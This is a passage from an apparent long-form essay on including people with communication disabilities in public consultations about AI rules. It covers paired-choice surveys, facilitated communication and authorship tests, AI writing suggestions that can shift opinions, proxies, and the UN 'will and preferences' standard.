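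### Choosing between things

Pointing to one of two things requires less language than rating a statement. Economists use a more elaborate version, the discrete choice experiment, in which people choose repeatedly between options that differ in several features, and analysts work out from those choices how much each feature matters. A person might have to keep four facts in mind to choose between a fast assistant that shares their data and a slow one that does not.

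Psychologists who work in care homes use simpler choices between real objects. In *Making Preference Assessments More Acceptable and Effective for People with Dementia*, Bigwood, Staples and Sharp (2026) offered books, puzzles and similar items to four people aged 80 to 96. One of them, Dorothy, chose a drawing pad and pens but had not used them by the next session. She also kept offering the researchers tea, and they suspected she was choosing out of politeness. They began telling her that they were not selling the items and that she could not offend anyone. Another participant, Luka, suggested they ask why he chose each item, and they did.

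Repeating a choice can also confuse people. Bigwood and colleagues cite an earlier study in which a participant asked, "Why are you asking me again? I thought I just did this." An interviewer asking about AI should therefore explain that some choices will come up twice, and that nobody in the room wrote the replies.

Pooling answers can hide a difference between groups, even when everyone answers the same simple question. Collins, Martyr and colleagues (2023), in *Methods and approaches to facilitate inclusion of the views, perspectives and preferences*, review seven studies of people with moderate to severe dementia and find no communication tool clearly better than the others. In one study, which they rated as poor quality, care-home residents and staff voted for colours. Blue led among residents, with 10 votes to mauve's 3.75. Staff gave 8.5 votes to mauve and one to blue, so mauve won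 the combined count by 12.25 to 11. Analysts who pool answers should also report each group's answers separately.

### Ranking four chatbot replies two at a time

OpenAI asked participants to rank four replies at once, but an interviewer could show two at a time. This fits the analysis in the follow-up study by Hitzig and colleagues, who split each ranking into pairs of replies and counted which reply won each pair.

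Call the replies A, B, C and D. Finding a favourite takes three choices: A against B, C against D, and then one winner against the other. A full ranking takes at most five:

1. Suppose A beats B, C beats D, and A beats C. A is in first place after three choices.
2. The interviewer shows B and C. If B wins, the order is A, B, C, D, and the ranking is complete after four choices.
3. If C wins, C is second. The interviewer shows B and D to settle third place, which makes five choices.

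No method can guarantee a full ranking of four replies from four two-way choices, because four replies have 24 possible orders and four such choices can distinguish only 16.

This procedure takes every answer at face value. To check the answers, the interviewer can show all six possible pairs, and then show each pair again in the opposite order, for a total of 12 choices. A person who really prefers A to B should pick A both times. The results differ sharply between people who follow a preference and people who do not:

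| How the person chooses | Pairs with the same winner in both orders |
|---|---|
| Follows a steady preference | 6 of 6 |
| Picks at random | 3 of 6 on average |
| Always picks the last reply shown | 0 of 6 |
| Always picks the shorter reply | 6 of 6 |

A person who picks at random has a 1 in 2 chance of being consistent on any pair, and so a 1 in 64 chance of being consistent on all six. The chance of being consistent on none is also 1 in 64, so a score of zero suggests a habit such as always choosing the last reply. Intermediate scores are harder to interpret, because someone might have clear favourites but choose by position when two replies seem equally good. The inconsistent pairs would then be the ones where the replies seemed equally good to that person.

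A weaker check is whether the choices form a ranking. They don't if somebody prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. When the interviewer asks about each pair of four options once, the six choices can come out in 64 ways, and 24 of these form a ranking, so random choices would pass this check three times in eight.

Neither check detects a person who always picks the shorter reply. They may prefer short answers, or they may be coping with text they cannot follow. The interviewer could find out which by including a pair in which the shorter reply is obviously bad, for example because it insults the user.

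The full set of 12 choices is tiring. Each choice involves two replies, so the person goes through 24 replies instead of four, or 3,600 words per prompt if each reply is 150 words. Even if the replies were short enough for the woman with aphasia to make each choice in 30 seconds, five prompts would take her half an hour and 20 would take two hours. The check could also cause the habit it is meant to detect, because a tired person may start picking the last reply, which is the easiest to remember.

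Spreading the checks over the whole session is better. The interviewer could use the five-choice ranking for each prompt and repeat only two of its pairs in the opposite order. Five prompts would then take at most 35 choices instead of 60, and someone choosing at random would have only a 1 in 1,024 chance of answering all ten repeated pairs consistently. The interviewer could also stop after any prompt and keep the rankings already completed.

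When people answer by choosing between replies, the main loss is their reasons. Two people may both choose the reply that tells a worried user to see a doctor, one because it is cautious and the other because it is brief. If the developer then writes a rule in favour of caution, it will have misread the person who wanted a brief reply.

An interviewer can learn some of a person's reasons by offering cards such as "too long", "too bossy", "kind" and "something else", but analysts should not treat the chosen cards as equivalent to reasons that people wrote unprompted. Choices between pairs also don't show how strongly a person feels, which OpenAI's rating scale was meant to capture.

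Shortening the replies to 20-word summaries may also remove their tone, which matters if tone is what people disagree about. Reading the originals aloud would preserve the tone but require more memory and attention.

### Identical questions and equal access

Some survey designers would object that only identical questions are fair. They would argue that if every participant gets the same words, nobody can accuse the organiser of steering one group with its choice of pictures, and any difference between the groups' answers must come from the people answering. The concern about steering is reasonable, because an organiser who writes a separate version for disabled people can considerably influence what they seem to think.

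The conclusion about differences between groups is wrong, however. Suppose that 70% of people with aphasia support a privacy rule, like everybody else, but 40 out of 100 cannot follow the statement and press a button at random. Of the 60 who understand it, 42 support the rule, and about 20 of the other 40 will press the "support" button by chance. The survey will report 62% support. The eight-point gap comes from the people who could not follow the statement, but a reader may conclude that people with aphasia care less about privacy.

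Even for people who read well, identical wording is an uncertain standard for comparing answers. In an American experiment that Donald Rugg published in 1941, 62% of respondents said the country should not allow public speeches against democracy, but only 46% said it should forbid them when the question was worded that way, though the two questions mean nearly the same thing. The order of questions and of answer options can also change the results, so many surveys randomize it.

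AI developers already pool answers to questions that were not identical, as Anthropic did when it combined interviews in 70 languages. A translated question may be slightly stronger or more formal than the original, but few people would demand that everyone answer in English. Survey researchers look for translation errors by asking bilingual people both versions of a question. Organisers can likewise test an adapted questionnaire by giving the original and adapted forms to people who can use both.

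Researchers could give the standard version to 2,000 randomly chosen participants and the adapted version to another 2,000. If opinion on the question were evenly split, chance alone would rarely produce a difference of more than about three percentage points. A larger difference would show that the adaptation had changed the answers. Anthropic's Public Record survey was large enough to include such a test.

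Matching results would still not prove that the adapted version works for people who can use only that version. They may be more likely than the people in the test to agree with a question whatever it asks, or may recognise fewer of the pictures. The organiser would therefore also need to use opposite questions and reversed pairs in the sessions with disabled participants.

Simplifying a question differs from translating it because the person simplifying deliberately leaves out content that a translator would try to keep. If a simplified question about privacy omits the exception for emergencies, good pictures will not make it equivalent to the original. Analysts can pool the answers if they also ask everyone else the simplified question. Otherwise they should report the two sets of results side by side.

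The man with motor neurone disease can answer the standard questions, so none of this is a serious obstacle for him. The woman with aphasia could probably give comparable answers to simple choices, though not comparable reasons. The picture-board user could give comparable answers if he understands the scale and the pictures well enough, and an organiser would have to test that with him before combining his answers with anyone else's.

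## Whose answer it is when a person or an AI helps

The fourth premise is that the answers are the person's own. Suppose the picture-board user turns out to understand the scale and sorts ten cards about AI assistants the same way on two different days. His support worker sat beside him both times, explained two of the cards and once guided his hand back to the board. The ten answers are consistent, but they may be the support worker's. Software that finishes people's sentences can raise the same doubt.

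### Authorship and four kinds of help

Authorship means that the content of a message comes from the person credited with it. To judge whose answer it is, an analyst can imagine changing one view at a time. The answer is the person's own if it would have been different had the person held the opposite view, and would have stayed the same had the helper held the opposite view. This is true even if two relatives and a computer helped to produce it. If the answer would have changed with the helper's view but not with the person's, it is the helper's.

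Most help falls into four kinds:

| Kind of help | From a supporter | From software | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making a question clear | Explains "privacy" with an example from the person's life | Rewrites the question in short sentences | A one-sided example favours one answer |
| Interpreting an unclear message | Explains what a gesture usually means | Guesses the meaning of a misspelt word | A wrong guess replaces what the person meant |
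| Suggesting words | Offers a word the person is searching for | Lists likely next words | The person accepts a near miss to save effort |
| Supplying content | Answers "he'd want that" | Writes a whole reply from a profile | Nothing in the answer comes from the person |

Explaining a question can affect every answer that follows. A supporter who explains privacy by saying "like when your sister read your messages" has already taken a side. Suggesting words can also turn into supplying the answer. "Do you mean chicken?" helps somebody who wants chicken and can't find the word, but "Do you mean you're against it?" may give an opinion to somebody who had none.

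### How supporters repair and steer conversations

People who know someone well can often complete a message that a stranger would not understand. In examples Mao and colleagues collected from people with aphasia, one woman kept repeating "grad" until somebody offered "graduation". A man who could not find the word "sugar" said "coffee", and his mother understood. A wrong guess about a request like his is soon noticed, because the person is given the wrong thing. But if a supporter wrongly guesses that someone wants an AI assistant to keep secrets, nothing that happens afterwards is likely to reveal the mistake.

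Supporters also kept some of the interviews that Molini Pennacchia and colleagues held with young AAC users from failing. One participant said that he was sick, that it was too hard and that he didn't want to do it. The interviewer asked whether he wanted to stop. When his mother said that he uses these phrases with her to show his feelings, he answered yes. Without her, the interviewer might have ended the interview. His yes supports her interpretation but doesn't prove it, since some people say yes to whatever a parent suggests.

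A supporter can influence a person's answer without meaning to. Suppose a man has no view on a question and answers yes or no at random. His supporter expects a yes, so she takes a no as a sign that he has misunderstood, and explains the question again. If she asks up to three times and stops at the first yes, his final answer will be yes seven times out of eight. She would honestly report that she only helped him understand. An interviewer can limit this influence by deciding beforehand how many times a supporter may repeat a question, and by having the question repeated as often after a yes as after a no.

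Some participants in Molini Pennacchia and colleagues' study prepared their answers with a supporter and no interviewer present. The researchers asked them to fill in a table showing how far each response was the AAC user's own idea. A public-input process could easily do the same. Analysts could then calculate the results with and without the heavily assisted answers. If the two sets of results differed, they would know that help had mattered.

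The table depends on the participant and supporter noticing the help and reporting it honestly, and the same supporter may also help to fill it in. The table is more informative when the supporter sometimes admits to not understanding the participant, and an organiser should worry more about a supporter who never does. After one of Molini Pennacchia and colleagues' interviews, the interviewer noted that she and the supporter had both sometimes acknowledged not knowing what the participant meant.

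### Facilitated communication

The most notorious case of misattributed authorship in this field involved helpers who were mostly sincere. In facilitated communication, a helper called a facilitator supports a disabled person's hand, wrist, elbow or shoulder while the person points to letters. *Evidence of Authorship on Messages in Facilitated Communication* traces the method to Australia in the 1970s and 1980s, where Rosemary Crossley used it with teenagers who had cerebral palsy. Facilitators in the United States took it up in the early 1990s, mainly with autistic people. People nobody had thought could read seemed to type fluent sentences. *Presuming Autistic Communication Competence and Reframing Facilitated Communication* says the original aim was to withdraw the physical support as the person became more skilled.

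Researchers used a message-passing test to check who was choosing the words. The definition of authorship requires separating the speller's knowledge from the facilitator's, so each looks at a picture that the other cannot see. The speller then types what they saw, with the facilitator's help. If both saw a key, the word "key" could have come from either of them. If the speller saw a key and the facilitator saw a cup, "key" must have come from the speller and "cup" from the facilitator.

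Wheeler, Jacobson and colleagues published one of the best-known of these experiments in 1993. They tested 12 people at an autism programme in New York, working with nine facilitators. Staff considered the 12 their most competent users of the method. None of them correctly named a picture that their facilitator had not seen. When the two had seen different pictures, some of the typed words named the facilitator's picture. Critics compare the effect to a Ouija board, on which people move the pointer without realising it.

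Dozens of experiments in the 1990s indicated that the facilitator writes the messages in facilitated communication. The speech therapists' association, ASHA, reached the same conclusion in its 2018 position statement, *Facilitated Communication*, which relies on a series of systematic reviews. The latest of these found no new authorship studies since 2014. ASHA says that nobody should use the technique or treat its output as the disabled person's communication. It lists serious harms, including false allegations of sexual abuse and delays in getting access to methods that work.

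ASHA's statement explicitly exempts independent typing. The man with motor neurone disease selects letters with his eyes, and nobody holds his device or guides his gaze. The evidence against facilitated communication gives no reason to doubt his answers, or those of anyone else who uses a picture board, switch or speech device without a facilitator's influence. Organisers should explain this to their staff, because listeners already ask AAC users how the machine knew what to say.

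### Letterboards and the eye-tracking study

In two newer methods, the Rapid Prompting Method and Spelling to Communicate, the facilitator usually holds up a letterboard and prompts the speller but does not touch them. ASHA does not recommend the Rapid Prompting Method either, and *ASHA's Rapid Prompting Method (2018)* gives dependence on prompts and a lack of scientific validity as reasons. The letterboard methods have mostly not been put through the kind of tests that facilitated communication failed.

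In 2026, Schlosser and colleagues searched for experiments on these methods that controlled what the speller and the facilitator each knew. *Facilitated spelling* (Thinking Person's Guide to Autism, 2026), a commentary hostile to their review, reports that they checked 5,857 records and found no eligible study. The psychologist Vikram Jaswal, whose child uses Spelling to Communicate, objected that they had excluded eye-tracking, movement and style analyses in advance. The absence of eligible studies is not evidence that the methods fail. But *MAHA's Treatments for Autism* (KFF Health News, 2026) reports that the founders of both methods have declined to have them tested this way, so researchers' lack of interest can't fully explain why the studies are missing.

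In *Eye-tracking reveals agency in assisted autistic communication*, Jaswal, Wayne and Golino (2020) looked for evidence of authorship without a message-passing test. Nine nonspeaking autistic people, chosen because they were skilled letterboard users, wore eye-tracking glasses while an assistant read them a text and asked 24 questions about it. The assistant held the board but did not touch them. They pointed to roughly one letter a second, and 94% of the letters were correct. On average they looked at 71% of the correct letters before pointing to them, with a range of 32% to 99% between participants. They usually looked about half a second before pointing. Six of the nine never looked at the assistant while spelling.

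Jaswal and colleagues argue that cues could hardly work at this speed. The assistant would have to signal one of 26 letters, and the speller would have to notice, decode and act on the signal, all in about a second. The participants also paused longer between words than within them, and moved faster between letters that often occur together in English, as fluent typists do.

These measurements make it unlikely that participants held out a finger while the assistant moved the board under it, but they are weaker evidence about who composed the answers. More than half of the questions had only one answer, which the assistant knew because she had read the text and asked the questions. A speller who has reached "sunfl" also needs little or no cue from the assistant to find the next letter, since very few English words begin that way. Pauses between words could occur because the assistant is thinking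 of one word at a time. The linguist Katharine Beals argues against the study in *A recent eye-tracking study fails to reveal agency in assisted autistic communication* (2021).

Jaswal and colleagues avoided the message-passing test partly because an unfamiliar setting can make autistic people anxious. Beals replied in The Transmitter, a neuroscience news outlet, that wearing eye-tracking headgear might also make them anxious. Jaswal and colleagues also point out that speaking children get years of practice telling people things those people don't know, whereas letterboard teaching uses material the assistant already knows. Lack of practice could well explain why someone fails to name their own picture, but not why some spellers in the facilitated communication experiments typed the name of the facilitator's picture.

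Other researchers have looked for a contribution from the speller in the style of the text, as in *Individuals with developmental disabilities make their own stylistic contributions to text*. Even a clear result of this kind would leave room for doubt about whose opinion the text expresses, because one person might influence the phrasing while the other decides whether the answer is yes or no.

### What users say, and the dispute in 2026

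Many spellers and their families find the demand for tests insulting. The Autistic Self Advocacy Network's *ASAN Response To ASHA Position Statements* says it is dehumanising to assume that none of these users' messages are their own, and complains that ASHA did not work with self-advocates on its positions. Elizabeth Bonker, a 28-year-old speller whose mother holds her keyboard, told KFF Health News that calls for tests disrespect disabled people. Noah Simmons, 17, typed that he now had friends and could hold a conversation: "Im human now." His mother acknowledged that whoever holds the board could be steering the words, and the reporter saw Noah get lost when she stopped prompting him or holding the board.

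Some people learn to type alone. In *Why we need to study assisted methods to teach typing*, Jaswal, Prizant and colleagues (2026) describe nonspeaking autistic people who now type independently and partly credit the assisted teaching. They answered their critics in a second article, *Independent typers exist*. Jaswal told KFF Health News that he had met only a handful of independent typers among a couple of hundred spellers. The words these few people type now are plainly their own. Their success doesn't show who wrote their messages when someone was still holding the board, and it gives an organiser even less evidence about the spellers who never learned to type alone.

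The two sides have moved further apart in 2026. The US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., appointed Bonker to a federal autism panel, which in April passed a resolution calling communication programmes essential. She wants the government to pay for training in assisted spelling. In May the American Association on Intellectual and Developmental Disabilities (AAIDD) renewed its opposition. *AAIDD's Facilitated Communication and Rapid Prompting Method* lists eight other national organisations that do not support the methods and one that does, the Autism National Committee. In *A 30-Year Journey From Skepticism to Acceptance*, Prizant (2026), a speech therapist, explains why he came to accept assisted communication.

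An organiser of a consultation on AI doesn't have to settle this dispute, but does have to decide what to do with a speller's answers. If the facilitator is the real author, counting those answers would attribute opinions to somebody who may be unable to object. If that facilitator is a parent who also took part in the survey, it would count the parent's views twice. Rejecting every assisted speller would silence any whose answers are their own.

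The organiser could invite the speller and offer ways to answer that need no facilitator, such as touching one of two pictures on a table. Anything the speller types independently should count like anyone else's answer. The interviewer could also offer a gentle version of the message-passing test. The interviewer shows the speller a short film while the facilitator waits outside, and the speller then tells the facilitator what happened in it. A correct account would be strong evidence that this speller can communicate their own message. Failure would be harder to interpret, because anxiety could have caused it. Until a speller has passed, their assisted answers should stay in a separate file and out of the totals.

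An organiser who doubts whose answer it is would have the same doubts about a non-disabled participant who could answer only while a relative held the keyboard and prompted them. That makes this different from quizzing disabled people before they consent, although some AAC users would say the insult is the same.

### When software finishes the sentence

A language model can supply words much faster than any human supporter. In a 2023 study by Valencia, Cave and colleagues, *"The less I type, the better"*, twelve AAC users tested a tool built on models much weaker than today's. The tool lengthened short replies, used background information to answer questions about their lives, and turned a few words into a request for help. The users thought it could save them time and effort, but they wanted the phrases to match their own style and preferences.

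Griffiths, Broomfield and colleagues (2025), in *AI, Communication Aids and the Challenge of Authentic Authorship*, argue that some uses of language models in voice aids are similar enough to facilitated communication to carry the same ethical risk. In one demonstration, they typed only the other speaker's lines, which mentioned the rain and a pub crawl on Friday. ChatGPT produced the AAC user's side of the conversation without any input from the user, including a reply that rain can be cosy. A listener would have heard a pleasant chat between two people.

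In their other demonstration, they gave ChatGPT a short profile of a woman from Mansfield who likes Marvel comics and Manchester City, and it produced small talk whenever they typed "next". These replies sound personal, which makes the problem harder to notice. If a relative or therapist wrote the profile, the messages express that person's beliefs about the user. In a consultation on AI, if somebody else had described the user as "worried about privacy", the AI could turn those three words into 20 fluent answers in favour of privacy rules.

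Griffiths and colleagues do not think every voice aid with a language model would work like this. They distinguish between a user who understands a generated message and chooses it, and one who does not understand what the system is producing. The man with motor neurone disease reads every suggestion and can refuse it, whereas someone whose hand is held by a facilitator may have no way to refuse.

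Refusing takes time, however. Suppose the software offers him a 20-word sentence that is nearly what he means. He can accept it with one selection, or spend ten minutes writing his own at two words a minute. If he accepts, the organiser learns only that the sentence was close enough that he chose not to spend ten minutes replacing it. Since he may also accept more predicted text as he tires, the software could supply the most content when he is least able to correct it. Frisch and colleagues suggest recording when users accept a close-enough prediction and when they feel they have to edit it.

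The woman with aphasia faces a different risk, because she may be unable to check the sentence. Her words "doctor … no … home" could become "I don't want the doctor to come to my home" or "The assistant should not tell my doctor what I do at home." Both are fluent and fit what she said. Once the software has picked one, an analyst can't see that her words could have meant something else. It would be safer to show her both meanings as pictures, with a card for "neither".

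### Do writing suggestions change opinions?

Researchers can test whether software is shaping a person's answer much as they tested facilitators, by changing what the helper contributes and seeing whether the answer changes too. To test this for opinions, they can give some writers suggestions that favor one view and give others suggestions that favor the opposite view. If the writers' answers follow the suggestions, the software is contributing part of the content.

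In 2023, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society (*Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*). Some wrote alone, and others had an assistant that the researchers had set up to favour one side. The assistant was based on GPT-3, a model long out of date. People who wrote with it tended to argue its side. In a survey afterwards, which everyone answered without help, their stated opinions had also shifted towards that side.

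*Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues*, by Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, reports two experiments with a total of 2,582 people. Biased suggestions again shifted the attitudes that participants reported afterwards, and most participants did not notice the bias. Suggestions made while people were writing had a stronger effect than similar points presented as ordinary text. Warning people about the bias beforehand, or telling them about it afterwards, did not remove the effect.

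Most of these participants could presumably have typed a sentence of their own in seconds. An AAC user who needs ten minutes to write the same sentence has a much stronger reason to accept a suggestion, and might be more open to influence. But long experience with prediction software may make AAC users harder to influence. The experiments also measured attitudes soon after the writing task, so they don't show whether the change lasts.

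An organiser who asks "Is this what you think?" at the end of a session can catch a wrong word, but can't tell whether the suggestions changed the person's opinion. In the picture-naming tests, the speller still knew that they had seen a key, whatever the facilitator typed. But a writer whose opinion has shifted may sincerely approve the finished text and defend it the next day. The organiser therefore needs to know what the person thought before the suggestions appeared.

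### When a model helps write the rules for models

Suppose an AAC user answers a developer's survey with a keyboard whose suggestions come from that developer's model. The developer has trained the model to favour some kinds of answer, so the suggestions may favour the developer's existing rules. If the user accepts the suggestions, the developer receives its own view back as evidence of public support, and may train the next model on it.

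Suppose that 40% of participants support a rule and the rest oppose it when they write unaided, but 30% of each side accept whatever the software suggests. If it always suggests supporting the rule, the survey will show 0.7 × 40% + 30% = 58% in favour. The developer adopts the rule, the next model also suggests supporting it, and the next survey shows 58% again. If the first model had suggested opposing the rule, every survey would have shown 28% in favour. On these assumptions, the first model's suggestion determines the majority for any rule with true support between about 29% and 71%.

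The error would shrink if the model varied its suggestions to match the previous result. If 58% of its suggestions favoured the rule, the next result would be about 45%, the one after that about 42%, and later results would approach the true 40%. But this works only if people keep their own opinions while they write, and the experiments with biased assistants suggest that some do not.

AAC users are too few to cause such a loop on their own. Even if all five in a panel of a thousand accepted a suggestion they disagreed with, the overall result would change by only half a percentage point. But any separate result for AAC users could be badly wrong. The larger danger comes from everyone else who writes with AI. In a small 2023 study, Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West estimated that between a third and nearly half of the online workers they hired for a writing task used a language model to do it.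 An organiser who worries about AI in a speech device should therefore ask all participants whether AI helped them answer.

### Everyone relies on other people

Jaswal and colleagues defend assisted spelling partly by arguing that all speakers influence one another. The assistant in their study sometimes said a word aloud before the participant had finished spelling it, and speaking people complete each other's sentences too. Griffiths and colleagues, who reject facilitated communication, also stress that AAC users and their partners build meaning together. Voters hold politicians responsible for the speeches they read out, even when somebody else wrote them.

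This is a good reason not to demand that disabled people answer without help. A participant who asked a friend what "bias" meant before voting would keep their vote, so the woman with aphasia should keep hers even though her sister explained the question. It also doesn't matter if someone first heard an opinion from their mother, as many people did.

The argument doesn't justify counting an answer that somebody else determined. The politician could have refused the speech, changed it or disowned it the next day. Two friends who finish each other's sentences can each say "No, that's not what I meant." The test is whether the participant has a workable way to do the same. In conversation, an AAC user may be happy for a partner or a model to contribute half of a joke. But a survey organiser attributes a position to one named or numbered person, so they need better evidence of whose position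 it is.

### Safeguards for helped answers

The least demanding safeguard against AI influence is to ask for the person's position before any suggestions appear. In two minutes, the man with motor neurone disease could choose "agree" or "disagree" with one selection and add four words of his own, such as "family should not know". The software could then turn these into a full paragraph. Analysts would take his position from what he selected and wrote unaided, and use the paragraph only to understand his reasons. This takes him far less effort than writing without prediction, and a biased suggestion cannot change a choice he has already made.

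When someone can't answer without suggestions, the suggestions should be easy to reject. The software could offer one sentence for the rule, one against it and one that is undecided, in random order, and always let the person choose "none of these" with a single selection. These options still limit what a person can say, but they don't all favor the same answer. Human supporters can do something similar by offering at least two possible meanings whenever they interpret a message.

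Organisers can see how an answer came about from a log of what the person entered, what the software offered, and what the person accepted, changed or deleted. Someone who accepted 19 of 20 suggestions within a second of seeing them probably did not read them all. Someone who rejected several and rewrote the ending was clearly making choices. But a log also stores discarded thoughts that most people would rather keep private, and privacy was a top priority for the autistic adults in Kudryashov's design sessions. Organisers should therefore limit the log to the survey answers, show participants what it contains, and delete it after the check. They should ask the same of non-disabled participants who write with AI.

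Asking again on another day is most useful if the helper changes too, because the same supporter or software may influence both answers in the same way. The woman with aphasia could answer with her sister's help in one session and, in the next, with help from a trained stranger who doesn't know what she said before. The stranger will miss some of her signals and probably lose a few answers, but a clear yes that turns into a clear no is more worrying.

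With enough participants, an organiser can tell whether parents who help are influencing the answers or simply share their child's views. Suppose 60 people each answer the survey once with a parent's help and once with a stranger's, half of them starting with the stranger, and the parents fill it in separately for themselves. If participants agree with their own parent on 80% of the questions when the parent helps and 78% when the stranger helps, the families probably think alike. If agreement falls to 55% with the stranger, the parents were probably shaping the answers, or the stranger was misunderstanding many of them. Recordings of the sessions would help to show which.

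An extra session of this kind would add about two hours of staff time per person to the six estimated earlier. If all of the roughly 35 people with communication needs in a panel of a thousand took part, that would add about 70 hours. The man with motor neurone disease, who answers alone, does not need the session. Organisers could reserve it for people who depend on one supporter, and for questions where their answers might affect a rule.

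## People for whom no adapted method is reliable

The woman with no reliable yes or no has never given an answer that an organiser could check with a different helper on another day. Facilitated communication would not solve this problem, because the words are probably the facilitator's. Specialists should keep looking for a signal, for instance with a switch that responds to a very slight movement, but they may not find one.

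A person for whom no adapted method is reliable still has interests in how AI behaves. Her carers may ask a chatbot how to calm her, software may be used to assess from a video whether she is in pain, and a company may store that video. These things can make her life better or worse whether or not she has an opinion about them. Public-input processes collect opinions, so organisers who want to include her have to find a substitute for hers.

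### How well proxies know the person

Researchers test proxies by giving the same questions, usually about quality of life, to a person who can answer and to somebody who answers for them. *Quality of Life Outcomes in a Community Cohort of Adults* compared the two kinds of answer for adults with intellectual disabilities in Ireland. The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.91 for independence but 0.69 for wellbeing, where 1 would mean that they rise and fall exactly together. An observer can see how much somebody does alone, but has to guess at part of how they feel.

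*Cross-cultural validation of the Bengali version KIDSCREEN-27 quality of life questionnaire* found a similar gap for 64 adolescents with cerebral palsy. Their agreement with their proxies was 0.7 for physical wellbeing and 0.5 for psychological wellbeing, where 1 is perfect agreement. In the comparison group of 173 adolescents, both figures were 0.7. The sample was small, and the true figure for psychological wellbeing in the cerebral palsy group could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.7.

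A high correlation can also hide a constant error. If every proxy's rating is ten points below the person's own, the correlation is still perfect. Proxies tend to rate too low, according to *Exploring the views of being a proxy*, which cites studies of people with dementia, stroke and intellectual disabilities. Asking them to answer as the person would may not help. In *Examining interrater agreement between self-report and proxy-report responses*, relatives of 63 aged-care residents filled in the questionnaire twice, once with their own opinion and once as they thought the resident would. On average, the residents rated their own lives higher than their relatives did either time.

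Relatives are not always accurate proxies, and sometimes no proxy does well. Sakka, Igarashi and colleagues (2020), in *Agreement Between Proxy-Rated and Self-Reported Quality of Life for Persons With Dementia*, found that homecare nurses' ratings were more closely associated with the reports of people with dementia than relatives' ratings were. *Is it feasible to assess self-reported quality of life* describes a sign-language questionnaire for deaf people with intellectual disabilities. Their ratings correlated with their answers to a second questionnaire, but none of three proxy ratings correlated significantly with those answers.

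Others trust proxies more. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Down Syndrome Stereotypes in LLM-Based Personas*, argue that caregivers can report accurately on emotional, physical and social life when a person with Down syndrome cannot give direct feedback. The Irish correlations are high enough to give this some support. But researchers can measure agreement only for people who can answer, and *Exploring the views of being a proxy* warns that the results may not apply to those who can't. The woman's mother has had decades of practice at reading her, but her daughter has never plainly told her when she was wrong.

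None of these studies asked about rules for AI. A test of proxies on that subject would need to compare their accuracy with that of guessing the majority view. If 80% of the public want assistants to keep health information private, a proxy who knew nothing about the person could say yes and be right about 80% of the time. An organiser could ask the partners of people like the man with motor neurone disease to predict those people's answers, and check whether the partners were right more often than that. If they weren't, there would be little reason to think the woman's mother could do better than guessing the majority view.

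### Approach, avoidance and distress

Carers and researchers can also watch what she does. *Characterisation of Quality of Life and Its Utility as a Descriptor* (Ballard and Chapman, 2026) reviews 31 studies of quality of life in adults with severe or profound intellectual disabilities. Some researchers used rating scales for mood, interest or signs of pain, and others measured heart rate, breathing or sweating.

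In a simple version of the method, a carer puts two things in front of her, such as a music player and a soft blanket. Turning towards one, reaching for it or relaxing counts as approach. Turning away or stiffening counts as avoidance, and crying or a sudden change in breathing counts as distress. The carer repeats the choice many times and swaps the sides, because she may find it easier to turn right. A second observer scores a video without knowing the first observer's scores.

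The same approach works for some questions about technology. Suppose her care home installs an assistant that announces visitors in a synthetic voice. Staff could switch the voice on for one randomly chosen day in each of ten pairs of days, while an observer scores how calm she looks in silent video taken when nobody is visiting. If the voice made no difference, there would be only about a 1% chance of her being calmer on the day without the voice in at least nine of the ten pairs. If that happened, her own behavior would give staff a good reason to turn the voice off.

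Even at this level, the readings are uncertain. Her heart may beat faster from fear or from excitement, and a bad day may be due more to constipation than to the assistant. Ballard and Chapman found no agreed definition of a good quality of life for people with profound intellectual disabilities, and concluded that existing scales are not sensitive enough to detect changes from health treatments.

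This method cannot be used for most rules about AI systems. She can react to a voice because she hears it, but she cannot perceive whether the company keeps her recordings for a month or ten years, or how a chatbot answers a stranger's question about an election. Her dislike of the voice is also only a preference about her own room, not a judgment that assistants should never speak aloud to anyone.

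### "Best interpretation of will and preferences"

Courts and carers have to make decisions for people like her anyway, and lawyers have argued for years about how they should do it. *General comment No. 1* (2014), from the UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, interprets Article 12 of the UN disability convention, which guarantees equal recognition before the law. Under its interpretation, states must replace decisions made on a person's behalf with support for the person's own decisions. If nobody can determine what an adult wants after significant efforts, the decision must follow the "best interpretation of will and preferences" rather than the person's "best interests".

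Suppose the woman could move to a larger home with better physiotherapy. A doctor who has never met her could argue that the move is in her best interests because it would protect her health. But somebody has to look at her life so far to interpret her will and preferences. If she stiffens in noisy rooms and relaxes with one carer, the best interpretation may be that she would rather stay. The comment also protects the right to take risks and make mistakes, so the worse physiotherapy in her current home would not be enough on its own to justify moving her.

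The difference is often smaller in practice. English law still uses a best-interests standard, but the Mental Capacity Act 2005 requires decision-makers to consider the person's wishes, feelings, beliefs and values.

The comment has met strong criticism. Melvyn Freeman and colleagues argued in *The Lancet Psychiatry* in 2015 that a complete ban on deciding for other people could damage disabled people's rights to health and even to life, for example when someone in a psychiatric crisis refuses treatment. The psychiatrist George Szmukler has pointed out that a person's lasting will and present preferences can conflict, in which case an instruction to respect both is not much help. Canada ratified the convention with a reservation that lets it keep substitute decision-making in appropriate circumstances. The committee has kept its position, and in 2025 it told North Korea to abolish guardianship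 and every other form of substituted decision-making (International Disability Alliance, 2025).

The most serious objection to interpreting the wishes of a woman with a lifelong profound disability is that there may be very little evidence to interpret. The less evidence there is, the more the decision is the interpreter's own, whatever the law calls it.

The comment concerns decisions with legal effect and doesn't require a company to consult anyone about a chatbot. An organiser could still apply its standard by asking what in her life is relevant to each question. Her years of distress when strangers handle her are relevant to whether a care robot should touch people without a familiar person in the room. For most questions, such as how an assistant should present arguments about immigration, nothing in her life is relevant, so the form would need a box for "no basis for an interpretation".

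The comment also recommends advance planning, in which people state their wishes for a time when they may be unable to communicate them. This could help many people with dementia. Someone in the early stages could answer a consultation and say how long the answers should stand. Their later behaviour may seem to contradict those answers, a conflict that Dworkin and Jaworska disagreed about. The woman, however, has never been able to state any wishes in advance.

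### Francis and Silvers on trustees, and Kittay on dependency

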